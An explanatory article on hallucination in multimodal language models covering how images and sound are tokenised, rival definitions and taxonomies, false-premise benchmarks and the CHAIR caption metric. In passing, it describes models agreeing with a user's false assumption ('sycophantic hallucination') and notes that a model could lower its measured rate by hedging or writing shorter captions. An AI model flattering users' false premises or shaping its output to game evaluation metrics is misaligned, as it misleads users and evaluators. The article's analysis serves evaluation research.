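# Hallucination in multimodal language models: what it is, how it is measured on captions and questions, and how spectral methods try to detect it

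## How a model turns an image or a sound into text

A multimodal language model takes images, video or sound as input as well as text, and answers in text. (Papers on models that take images mostly call them vision-language models, VLMs or LVLMs.) Researchers use the word hallucination when part of the answer has no support in the input, such as when the text mentions a dog that isn't in the picture. With text-only models the word often refers to false statements about the world, but with multimodal models it mostly refers to a mismatch between the text and the picture, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*. Researchers count these mismatches on labelled images and recordings. They also build detectors, which give each output a score meant to be higher when the output is hallucinated. Many detectors compute the score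 from numbers inside the model, which are hard to interpret without some idea of what the model does with a picture.

Suppose someone asks a model to describe a photograph of a grey cat asleep on a sofa, with a closed laptop beside it. The photograph contains no dog.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. A photograph has no text tokens to look up, so a multimodal model has to use the pixels to compute vectors that its language model can process in the same way as token embeddings.

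Most models do this with two extra parts. In Qwen3-VL, for example, a family of models from Alibaba described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A two-layer network called the merger then compresses each block of 2×2 patch vectors into one vector of the length the language model uses. If the encoder divides the cat photograph into a 32-by-32 grid, it computes 1,024 patch vectors, which the merger turns into 256 visual tokens. These go into the input alongside the typed request. From then on, they are in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, according to a description of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL in *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

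This design goes back to LLaVA, a 2023 model that connected its image encoder to its language model with a single matrix. In the notation of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, the encoder produces image features $Z_v$, and multiplying them by a trainable matrix $W$ gives visual tokens $H_v$ of the same length as word embeddings. Bai and colleagues describe other designs in which a fixed number of learned query vectors collect information from the image features through attention. They also describe one model, Fuyu-8B, that has no separate encoder.

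The encoder is usually pretrained. LLaVA's came from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for texts, that output vectors of the same length. CLIP is trained on batches of images with their captions. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors for an image and its own caption point in nearly the same direction (they have a high cosine similarity), while those for an image and another image's caption do not. Images and texts then share one space, where the cat photograph should be closer to "A photo of a cat" than to "A photo of a dog".

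A multimodal model of the LLaVA type uses only CLIP's image encoder. The language model has its own embedding space, which was not trained to match CLIP's, so the bridge has to connect the two. The Qwen team therefore trained its bridge, the merger, alone first, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, then trained all the parts together on about a trillion tokens. LLaVA's training also began with the bridge alone, on image-caption pairs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) reports that LLaVA's second stage used a large set of instructions and responses, many written by GPT-4.

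Models process sound in much the same way. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes resampling a recording to 16,000 measurements per second and converting it into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then reduces the number of time steps sixteenfold, so each audio token covers about 160 milliseconds. Ten seconds of the cat purring would become about 62 tokens, which join any text and images from the user in one sequence.

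### Hidden states and attention maps

The language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as its embedding, and each layer computes a new vector for it from its previous vector and those of other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. A visual token that covers the cat's ear has one hidden state at layer 5 and another at layer 20.

Tokens exchange information through attention. For token $i$, the layer computes a weight for every token $j$ up to and including $i$:

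$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the layer computes from the hidden states of the two tokens. The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1, and token $i$ receives information from the other tokens in those proportions. The matrix $A$ is called an attention map. A layer has several attention maps because it runs several attention computations ("heads") in parallel. When the model is about to write "laptop", a good deal of the weight should ideally be on the visual tokens that cover the laptop.

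Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In most current models the visual tokens come before the question, so their hidden states cannot depend on what the user asks (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026, *Encoded but Unused*). They are the same whether the question is "Is there a dog?" or "What colour is the cat?" The model can only select what matters for the question later, when the question and answer tokens attend to the visual ones.

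Some newer models do not have an attention map at every layer. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the Qwen3.5 language models use three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. These linear-attention layers keep a running summary of the earlier tokens and never compute $A$. The 9-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, so only 8 have an attention map.

### Choosing the next word

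After the last layer, an output head turns the hidden state of the final token into one score (a logit) for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Suppose the text so far is "A grey cat sleeps on a sofa beside a", and the only possible next words are "laptop" with a score of 3, "dog" with 2 and "cushion" with 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "dog" is 24%. At 0.5 it falls to 12%, and at 2 it rises to 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "laptop", the highest-scoring word, approaches 100%. The software draws a word at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

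A low temperature therefore protects only against errors from randomly sampling a lower-scoring word. If "dog" had the highest score, the model would mention a dog in every description of the photograph at a temperature near zero.

### Captioning and answering questions

Most of the research uses two tasks, captioning and visual question answering. In captioning, the model describes the input freely, and a good caption here would be "A grey cat sleeps on a sofa next to a closed laptop". In visual question answering, the user asks a specific question, such as whether there is a dog, and the answer is often a single word. This difference matters for hallucination because a question can mention a dog before the model has written anything, whereas in a caption the model has to introduce the dog itself.

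COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions and labels for 80 kinds of object, such as cats, dogs, laptops and couches. VQAv2 is a set of questions about COCO photographs, with human answers. It pairs the same question with similar photographs that have different answers. AudioCaps pairs short audio clips from YouTube with descriptions by human listeners.

### Where unsupported text gets in

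The encoder is an obvious possible cause of the error. If the laptop takes up only a few patches, its visual tokens may carry too little information to distinguish it from a book, and *Watch Closely* (2025) lists small objects among the things vision modules typically handle poorly. CLIP-type encoders also have well-known limits. But in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues selectively disabled attention in three CLIP-based models. They found that the encoder's output already held meaning the language model could readily use, and that when the visual tokens received less context from one another, the language model largely compensated.

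Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, go further and largely clear the encoder of blame. They took yes/no questions about objects that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, and used CLIP alone to compare each image with the text "A photo of a [object]". CLIP got 83% of them right, but always answering "yes" would have scored about 82%, because the reported precision and recall imply that the object was present in roughly four out of five of these questions. When the object was absent, which is the case that matters for hallucinations such as an invented dog, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time.

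Better evidence comes from Veikherman and colleagues, who asked two models of 7 billion parameters about the colour, material or shape of objects. For each question, they took the hidden states of the visual tokens on the object and ran them through the output head, as if each were about to produce a word. They checked whether the correct word, such as "grey", ranked above the alternatives, and trained a small classifier on the results from all layers to decide whether the hidden states contained the visual evidence for the answer. By this estimate, the model had encoded the evidence and failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Allowing for mistakes by the classifier, the lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the models' attention to the object's region corrected errors twice as often where the classifier had found evidence as where it had not. The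 study covers attributes of objects that are in the image, so it does not directly show why a model describes an object that is absent.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar disconnect on 83 examples where altering the image barely changed Qwen3-VL's answer. For each of six models, a simple classifier on the encoder's features could still distinguish altered images from originals with 72 to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The features therefore contained some information about the change, though not necessarily the information needed to answer the question.

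If the information often reaches the language model, something else must be outweighing it. One candidate is habit learned from text. Bai and colleagues give the example of a red banana that a model calls yellow, and *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) cites models that miscount the legs of a three-legged chicken because chickens normally have two. Ren and colleagues measured the effect by running LLaVA-1.5 with the image and its language model without it, then comparing the next-word probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, averaged 1.20 for right answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image changed the probabilities less when the answer was wrong. This correlation does not prove that habit caused the errors. The Qwen team gave Qwen3-VL a round of reinforcement learning partly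 to remove "strong but flawed knowledge priors", with exercises such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures.

Besides text habits, the image itself, as the model processes it, can also push the model toward an error. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examines 10,791 attribute questions whose correct answer was "no". On these questions, the image's contribution to the model's scores predicted false "yes" answers better than the model's leaning without a real image did.

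A more specific habit concerns objects that often occur together. Kitchens with refrigerators tend to have microwaves, and a model may report the microwave on the strength of the refrigerator. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *When Prompts Override Vision*. For each image they chose an object that is present, a random absent one, and an absent one that usually accompanies what the picture shows. They asked whether each was there. A fourth question took the plausible absent object for granted, and the model passed if it rejected the premise. For the cat photograph, the last two might be "Is there a dog?" and "What colour is the dog's collar?" On the 3,000 images whose candidate objects came from COCO's labels, the percentages of correct responses were:

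| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

When a question assumed a dog that wasn't in the image, LLaVA-1.5 almost never pointed out the mistake. Khayatan and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that the vision side is mostly good enough. That is probably too generous, since a model can deny that there is a statue at a baseball game without using much detail from the image. The drop from the third column to the fourth is harder to explain away, because both concern the same absent object and differ only in wording.

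A model's own earlier words can lead it to invent objects, much as a leading question can. Once a caption contains "a cat and", the next word has to continue that sentence, and every later word draws on it. Invented objects cluster toward the end of long descriptions. Bai and colleagues report one common explanation, that attention to the image weakens as the text grows. Zheng, Qian and colleagues, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that length itself is not the cause. They ran three older models on 500 COCO images, then either cropped each image to about a third of its area or added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made the invented objects appear earlier. They attribute this to the model running out of recognisable things to mention and continuing to describe anyway.

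The attention maps in the same study fit this account. Attention was concentrated on the relevant part of the image for real objects but spread out for invented ones, and two invented objects in the same caption tended to have similar maps. Invented objects also tended to recur. Zheng and colleagues gave each image five different prompts, and on average only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared under just one prompt. A model asked to describe the cat photograph again may well mention the same nonexistent dog.

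## What counts as a hallucination

Describing a dog that isn't in the photograph seems like a clear case of hallucination. The statement that the cat belongs to a family with children is harder to classify, because it may well be true although nothing in the photograph supports it. A caption that leaves out the laptop is also harder to classify. Researchers count different cases as hallucinations, so two papers can report very different rates for the same captions.

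### Conflict with the input and conflict with the world

Computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" as a positive term. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces it to software that fills in realistic detail when enlarging a low-resolution image. Language researchers used the word for a fault, which according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was at first a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document didn't support, even if it was true. Later it also came to mean fluent text that is false about the world, whether or not the model had a document to work from.

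These uses correspond to two terms, faithfulness and factuality. For text-only models, Bai and colleagues define a faithfulness hallucination as output that departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the model's own earlier text. A factuality hallucination is output that conflicts with verifiable facts about the world. A mismatch between text and image, the usual concern with multimodal models, is therefore a faithfulness hallucination.

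Chen and colleagues keep both terms for multimodal models. Their survey defines a hallucination as any inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge. Calling the apples in a picture peaches is a faithfulness error. Their examples of factuality errors include mistaking the Louvre in a photograph for the Egyptian pyramids and describing COVID-19-affected lungs in an X-ray as healthy. But both answers also misdescribe the image. An image has no text that states its content, so what someone can read from it depends on what they already know. This makes the two kinds of error harder to separate for an image than for a summary of a news article.

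Liu and colleagues describe the standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from the source but may be true. If the source shows a cat that isn't black, "the cat is black" is intrinsic and "the cat belongs to a family with children" is extrinsic. Not everyone uses the terms this way. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which mainly concerns text models, Cossio (2025) uses "extrinsic" for a conflict with the training data or reality, and counts a summary that omits crucial details of its source as "intrinsic".

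### Objects, attributes and relations

Most work on images sorts errors by what the text gets wrong. Bai and colleagues use three types, all under the heading of object hallucination:

- A category error names an object that is absent or gives an object the wrong category, such as a dog in the cat photograph.
- An attribute error gives a correctly identified object the wrong property, such as black fur.
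- A relation error gets the objects and their attributes right but misstates how they relate. *GLSim* (2025) has the example of a cat said to be sitting on a table when it is under it.

Other researchers use the same terms but define them differently. If a caption gives the wrong number of cats, Bai and colleagues count this as an attribute error, while Chen and colleagues count it as an object-level error. Chen and colleagues also group relations with events under a broader scene level. *HalLoc* (2025) instead uses "scene" as a fourth type, for errors about things like the weather or the place. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this type with events, which include invented actions and events in the wrong order. This suits its data, which include video and sound as well as images. Attribute hallucination rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

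If a caption invents a dog with a red collar, an annotator could count three errors: the dog, the collar and the colour. *HalLoc* avoids some of this double counting because its annotators mark only the word for the nonexistent object, as an object hallucination, and ignore the object's attributes and relations. For a relation error, however, they mark both objects and the words that connect them, so a count of marked words would give "cat under the sofa" more weight than an invented dog.

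Many studies test only whether the named objects are in the image. *GLSim* does this for its main results, citing the lack of comprehensive word-level benchmarks for attributes and relations in free text. It also includes a smaller test of attributes and relations on captions of 500 COCO images, with reference answers supplied by another multimodal model, GPT-4o.

Whether leaving out an object counts as hallucination is less settled. Bai and colleagues list omission as a failure mode but say that studies of object hallucination mostly don't cover it. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) counts both fabrication hallucinations, in which the model names an object that isn't in the image, and omission hallucinations, in which it fails to identify or describe one that is.

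### Attempts at a single definition

Yang and colleagues propose one rule for images, video and sound. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of facts that one can derive from the input. An output $\hat{y}$ is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim $\phi(\hat{y})$ outside that set:

$$\exists\, \phi(\hat{y}) \notin \mathcal{G}$$

A claim can fall outside $\mathcal{G}$ because the input contradicts it (an intrinsic hallucination) or doesn't support it (an extrinsic one). The rule covers both kinds, and it counts the family with children as a hallucination even if the family exists.

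Liu and colleagues propose a narrower rule for a wider range of tasks. Whoever designs a test has to specify a reference world $W$, which determines what is true, and a view, which is the part of that world the model can observe. The designer also needs a conflict policy $P$, which determines which source wins when two of them disagree. Given an input $x$, each claim $c$ then has one of three values:

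$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

An output is hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false. A claim with the value "unknown" does not count as false. For example, suppose a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital. A model that names a capital anyway is hallucinating. If it also claims that Freedonia has two million people, the value of that claim is unknown.

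For the cat photograph, the reference world could be what the photograph shows, with the photograph overriding both the user's words and the model's tendencies. Someone still has to decide how to judge claims about objects that are out of sight. If no dog is visible, "there is a dog in the picture" is false, but "there is a dog in this home" is unknown, since a dog could be in the kitchen. Liu and colleagues face the same problem with a web page. They stipulate that the page's code lists every button, so a claim that the page has a button missing from the code is false rather than unknown.

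They want to reserve "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world, and to exclude models that are uncertain but have learned from training to sound confident. Another weakness of their account is that the formal rule doesn't make this distinction, because it depends only on whether the claims are false. This matters for images because Veikherman and colleagues estimated that LLaVA-1.6 had encoded the evidence for the right answer in most of its attribute errors. It is debatable whether such a model has a wrong picture of the world. The formal rule counts the error either way, and it is the only part of the account that someone can apply without looking inside the model.

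Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, take the broadest view. Their benchmark, UniHall, has three groups of errors:

- Object errors concern existence, attributes and relations.
- Instruction errors include distorting the context in the prompt, answering a question that has no answer, and agreeing with a user's false assumption.
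- Knowledge errors are made-up facts, references and details.

One of their examples of a failure to refuse is answering "7" when asked for the last digit of pi. That answer is wrong, but the error has nothing to do with an image. A single rate for all three groups therefore covers much more than mismatches between image and text.

### The nested sets of Sarkar and Das

Sarkar and Das (2025), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, apply their definition to whole outputs, with no division into claims. They start from the set $\mathcal{X}$ of everything the model could output. Inside it lies $\mathcal{K}$, the plausible set, and inside that lies $\mathcal{K}_g$, the set of verified truths:

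$$\mathcal{K}_g \subseteq \mathcal{K} \subset \mathcal{X}$$

$\mathcal{K}_g$ contains only outputs that are verifiably correct, on empirical evidence or direct observation. $\mathcal{K}$ also contains plausible facts, completions that suit the context, and inferences that fit the prompt and background knowledge, whether or not anyone can verify them. An output $x$ is a hallucination only if it lies outside the plausible set:

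$$x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{K}$$

Sarkar and Das classify outputs between the two inner sets as "strictly not hallucination" because they are plausible, even though they have no grounding.

If ordinary plausibility is enough for a caption to belong to $\mathcal{K}$, then "a dog on the sofa" is not a hallucination even when the photograph shows no dog. The same goes for calling a red banana yellow, and for other errors that come from habits learned from text. This definition would therefore miss many of the errors that the field set out to measure, and would mostly catch nonsense such as "the sofa is asleep on the cat".

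In an appendix to the same paper, Sarkar and Das define $\mathcal{K}$ differently. For an image-caption pair, it is the set of captions grounded in the image. Their example of a member is "A cat on a sofa", and their example of a hallucinated caption is "A dog playing with a ball". The second caption is plausible, so it can only be outside $\mathcal{K}$ because it doesn't match the image. But if $\mathcal{K}$ contains only grounded captions, it has few or no members outside $\mathcal{K}_g$, and the nested sets lose their purpose.

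On a more charitable reading, "aligned with the prompt" could mean compatible with the photograph, since Sarkar and Das allow the prompt to include an image. The dog would then be outside $\mathcal{K}$, while the family with children would be inside it but outside $\mathcal{K}_g$. This reading would make sense of all three sets and bring the definition close to that of Liu and colleagues, but it still doesn't fit the appendix, where plausible captions have to be grounded. The choice of reading affects the rest of their theory because the measure of hallucination they build on these sets is zero for every output inside $\mathcal{K}$.

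### Six statements about the cat photograph

In this example, nothing in the photograph shows who owns the cat or who made the sofa. The table applies each definition, as worded, to five false or unsupported statements and to one true caption, "A grey cat sleeps on a sofa", which leaves out the laptop. "Yes" means the output is a hallucination, and a dash means the definition covers only the presence and absence of objects.

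| Definition | A dog is present | The cat is black | The cat lies under the sofa | The cat belongs to a family with children | The sofa is of a named make | The laptop is not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Yes (category) | Yes (attribute) | Yes (relation) | Unclear | Unclear | Listed, but rarely studied |
| Chen and colleagues, faithfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
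| Chen and colleagues, factuality | No | No | No | No | If wrong | No |
| Cossio, intrinsic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | If crucial |
| *Two Causes, Not One* | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues, photograph as reference world | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | If made up | If made up | No |
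| Sarkar and Das, main text taken literally | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sarkar and Das, caption example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that produced these six outputs would have a hallucination rate of 5 in 6 under Yang and colleagues' rule, 3 in 6 under Liu and colleagues', and zero under the literal reading of Sarkar and Das's main text. CHAIR, the standard measure for captions, checks only the objects a caption names against labels, so it would flag only the dog.

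Whether the make of the sofa can be checked depends on the reference world. The make is unknown if the reference is the photograph alone, but if it is the manufacturer's catalogue, someone could check the make, and a wrong name would be false.

### Reasonable inferences

People describing a photograph constantly infer things it doesn't show. They call a room a living room because it has a sofa, or call a cat a pet. Yang and colleagues' rule accepts anything that can be derived from the input, but a sofa doesn't prove that a room is a living room. Annotators who demand proof will count ordinary descriptions as hallucinations, while those who accept good guesses may also accept the family with children.

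Yang and colleagues dealt with this partly by keeping a sample in their benchmark only if all three annotators agreed on it, which removed about 24.3% of the initial samples. Agreement before filtering was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for sound, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The removed samples are probably the ones with debatable inferences, so hallucination rates and detector results on the benchmark mostly concern clear cases.

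Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, an unsupported guess raises the hallucination rate only if the reference world shows it to be false. They place "X is likely true" outside their framework because it isn't falsifiable, but they count "X is 70% likely" as falsifiable. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging, as in "there is probably a dog", without describing the photograph any more accurately.

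### Omissions

Rules that check claims one by one don't count omissions. If an image shows a cat, the caption "A cat" contains no invented object, however much else it leaves out. A model can therefore lower its measured hallucination rate by writing less, so comparing models that write captions of different lengths is unfair unless the comparison also measures how much of the image each one describes.

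Bai and colleagues defend the usual focus on false statements by pointing to a video description challenge, LSMDC, in which human judges valued correctness over specificity. That is a reasonable basis for evaluating captions for general readers, but it is less convincing for X-ray reports, which can leave out a tumour without stating anything false.

It is also useful to count omissions and fabrications separately because a combined rate could stay the same while a method replaced omissions with fabrications. *Two Causes, Not One* reports that existing methods for reducing omissions often increase fabrications. It attributes omissions to low confidence in mapping visual features, and fabrications to faulty associations in the space that images and text share.

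### Misreading and invention

Suppose a model is shown an image of a cat and writes "A dog sleeps on a sofa". It may have mistaken the cat for a dog, or it may have failed to use the image and written a common sentence about sofas. Chen and colleagues quote the psychological definition of hallucination, a percept-like experience without an external stimulus. Mistaking the cat for a dog doesn't fit this definition well, because there was an external stimulus.

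Bai and colleagues use one type of hallucination for both objects that aren't in the image and objects given the wrong category. Zhou and colleagues count a nonexistent object as an existence error and a cat called a dog as an attribute error. Counting wrong categories as attribute errors lowers the rate of existence errors without any change in the model. Under *Two Causes, Not One*, a caption that calls a cat a dog could count as two errors, since it fabricates a dog and omits the cat.

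Some taxonomies try to classify hallucinations by cause instead. *HalluScope* (2026) follows an earlier benchmark, MHALO, in separating perception errors, in which the model extracts the wrong information from the image, from reasoning errors, in which it draws a wrong conclusion from what it extracted. Liu and colleagues' HallusionBench distinguishes language hallucinations, where learned expectations override the image, from visual illusions, where the vision component misinterprets it. These distinctions are useful for fixing a model, because a better image encoder won't do much about errors that come from expectations learned from text. But identifying the cause takes an experiment, such as changing the image or examining the hidden states, because the caption alone doesn't reveal it.

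### Questions with a false premise

If a user asks what colour the dog's collar is and the image contains no dog, the answer "red" implies a dog only in combination with the question, so a checker that extracts claims from the answer alone can miss the error. Chen and colleagues define faithfulness partly as consistency with the user's input, but here the user's text assumes a dog and the image has none, so any answer that accepts one contradicts the other. Liu and colleagues' conflict policy resolves this if the test's designer has stated that the image overrides the question.

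Zhou and colleagues call agreement with a false premise sycophantic hallucination and classify it as an instruction error. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) concerns a more specific failure, in which the question introduces a plausible but absent object. The model keeps referring to that object as it reasons, which makes further hallucinations more likely.

Including questions that presuppose an absent object can raise the measured hallucination rate considerably, since the models that Khayatan and colleagues tested failed them more often than plain questions about the same objects. Failing such a question isn't quite the same as hallucinating, because an answer like "I can't make out a collar" doesn't reject the premise but contains no false claim.

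### How much the definition changes the rate

The hallucination rate depends on whether claims or whole outputs are counted, as well as on which errors are included. Yang and colleagues treat a whole output as a hallucination if it contains even one bad claim, as do Liu and colleagues. Image captions in Yang and colleagues' benchmark contain 4.2 claims on average. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a caption with four claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one error, and this chance rises with the length of the caption.

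The results of Zhou and colleagues show the effect of including different kinds of error. These are the percentages of hallucinated answers for two of the models they tested:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Object existence | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Object attributes | 21.1 | 27.8 |
| Object relations | 31.5 | 27.0 |
| Failure to refuse | 68.5 | 88.0 |
| Agreement with a false premise | 29.0 | 11.5 |
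| Made-up details | 45.5 | 26.0 |
| Made-up references | 7.0 | 38.5 |
| All questions | 26.0 | 29.8 |

GPT-5 has the lower overall rate, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B does better on object existence, which is what most research on object hallucination measures. On about 200 object-existence questions, GPT-5 made roughly 28 errors and Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 19, a difference that could be chance. The gap in agreement with false premises is wider and less likely to be chance. Excluding failures to refuse, which make up less than a tenth of the benchmark, would lower GPT-5's overall rate from 26.0% to about 22%.

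Even these figures depend on a narrow scoring rule. An answer counts as hallucinated only if an automatic check matches it to one of the wrong answers that annotators listed for the question. Any other answer counts as faithful, including an invention that no annotator anticipated. Zhou and colleagues also tried a broader measure, the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted. It agreed with human verdicts 64% of the time, compared with 74% for the narrow rule. This doesn't establish that people prefer the narrower definition, because the broader measure may be harder to automate.

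## Scoring captions against COCO's object labels

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) uses one of the narrowest definitions of hallucination, covering only COCO's 80 kinds of object. An object counts as hallucinated if a caption mentions it but neither COCO's labels nor its human-written captions for that photograph include it. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR because the usual scores, which measure similarity to human captions, could be higher for a caption with a hallucinated object than for one without. In the paper's example, a photograph shows a woman talking on a phone. One model's caption added that she was sitting on a bench, which wasn't there, and scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a popular similarity measure, while another model's caption mentioned only the woman and the phone and scored 0.54.

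### From a caption to two percentages

The program first splits the caption into words and makes each one singular. It then looks the words up in a list of synonyms, so that "sofa" counts as COCO's "couch" and "player" counts as "person". Two-word names need special handling, because otherwise "hot dog" would count as "dog". The program discards words that match none of the 80 categories.

The program also needs a reference set of objects for each image. It takes the labels that COCO's annotators attached to the outlined objects, then adds any objects it finds in the human captions by the same matching procedure. Any object in the model's caption that is missing from this set is a hallucination. CHAIR summarises the results as two rates:

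$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a model describes the cat photograph as "A cat and a dog lie on a sofa beside a laptop and a lamp". The program counts four objects: the cat, the dog, the sofa and the laptop. Only the dog is absent from the photograph, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/4. The caption contains at least one invented object, so $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. The program ignores the lamp, whether or not the photograph shows one, because COCO has no lamp category.

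The "s" in CHAIR_s stands for "sentence". In 2018 a caption was one sentence, so counting by sentence or by caption gave the same result. Captions now run to a paragraph, and the two counts can differ. If one sentence out of five mentions a dog that isn't in the image, the rate is 1 per caption but 1/5 per sentence. *Beyond Logits* (2026) describes the measure as a proportion of sentences, but its formula divides by the number of captions, as is usual.

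*ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) defines $\text{CHAIR}_i$ as a share of object mentions, so a model can also lower it by naming the same real objects again. The table shows this and some other effects for the cat photograph, assuming the reference set is the cat, the sofa and the laptop. Recall is the share of those three objects that the caption mentions.

| Caption | Mentions counted | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Recall |
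|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog lie on a sofa beside a laptop and a lamp. | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/3 |
| The same, then: The cat is asleep, the sofa is soft and the laptop is closed. | 7 | 1/7 | 1 | 3/3 |
| A black cat lies under a sofa beside an open laptop. | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/3 |
| A cat. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A cosy scene indoors. | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0/3 |

The third caption gets the cat's colour, its position and the state of the laptop wrong, but still has a perfect score. Word matching can also penalise a correct caption. "There is no dog in the picture" contains the word "dog", so the basic procedure counts a hallucinated dog. COCO's "mouse" category means a computer mouse, so a caption that correctly mentions a cat's toy mouse could count as wrong.

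On the standard test set, the models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested invented an object in 7.4 to 17.7% of their captions. Training a model to maximise CIDEr often increased this rate. For the TopDown model, it raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions from five models for 500 images. The correlation between CIDEr and the human ratings was 0.282, and it rose to 0.322 when they added $1-\text{CHAIR}_i$ to CIDEr. CHAIR therefore captures something people care about that CIDEr misses, although even the combined score explains little of their preferences.

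### Length and silence

Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious relation between caption length and hallucination rate, but their captions averaged about nine words. Multimodal models write much longer captions when asked for detail, and in these captions length and hallucination rate are strongly related.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, gave 12 models 25 differently worded requests to describe each of 256 COCO images. Wording had a large effect on length: the same request drew an average of 11 words from one model and 97 from another. For each model they plotted the hallucination rate under each request against the average length of the descriptions. The points lay close to a straight line, with correlations of 0.91 or higher for $\text{CHAIR}_s$ in every model. They then used each model's line to estimate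 its rate at a fixed length. These are the estimated percentages of captions with at least one invented object for six of the models:

| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 6.2 | 15.3 | 24.5 | 33.6 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 8.2 | 21.7 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 28.6 |
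| LLaVA | 14.5 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 32.0 |

At 20 words, InstructBLIP has the lowest hallucination rate of the 12 models, less than half of LLaVA's. By 60 words, its rate is higher than LLaVA's, so a ranking of these models means very little without a stated caption length.

Longer captions name more objects, which explains part of the increase, but not why $\text{CHAIR}_i$, the hallucination rate per object, also rises. InstructBLIP's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ goes from 2.4% at 20 words to 10.6% at 80. The objects a model adds when it writes more are more often hallucinated than the ones it names first.

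Wei and colleagues recommend their method, LeHaCE, because its scores vary less with the choice of prompts. With sets of five prompts, the relative standard deviation of Qwen-VL's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ fell from 0.34 for plain averages to 0.05 for LeHaCE. With only three prompts, the fitted line can give less consistent scores than an average, and for LLaMA-Adapter-v2 the deviation rose from 0.32 to 0.80.

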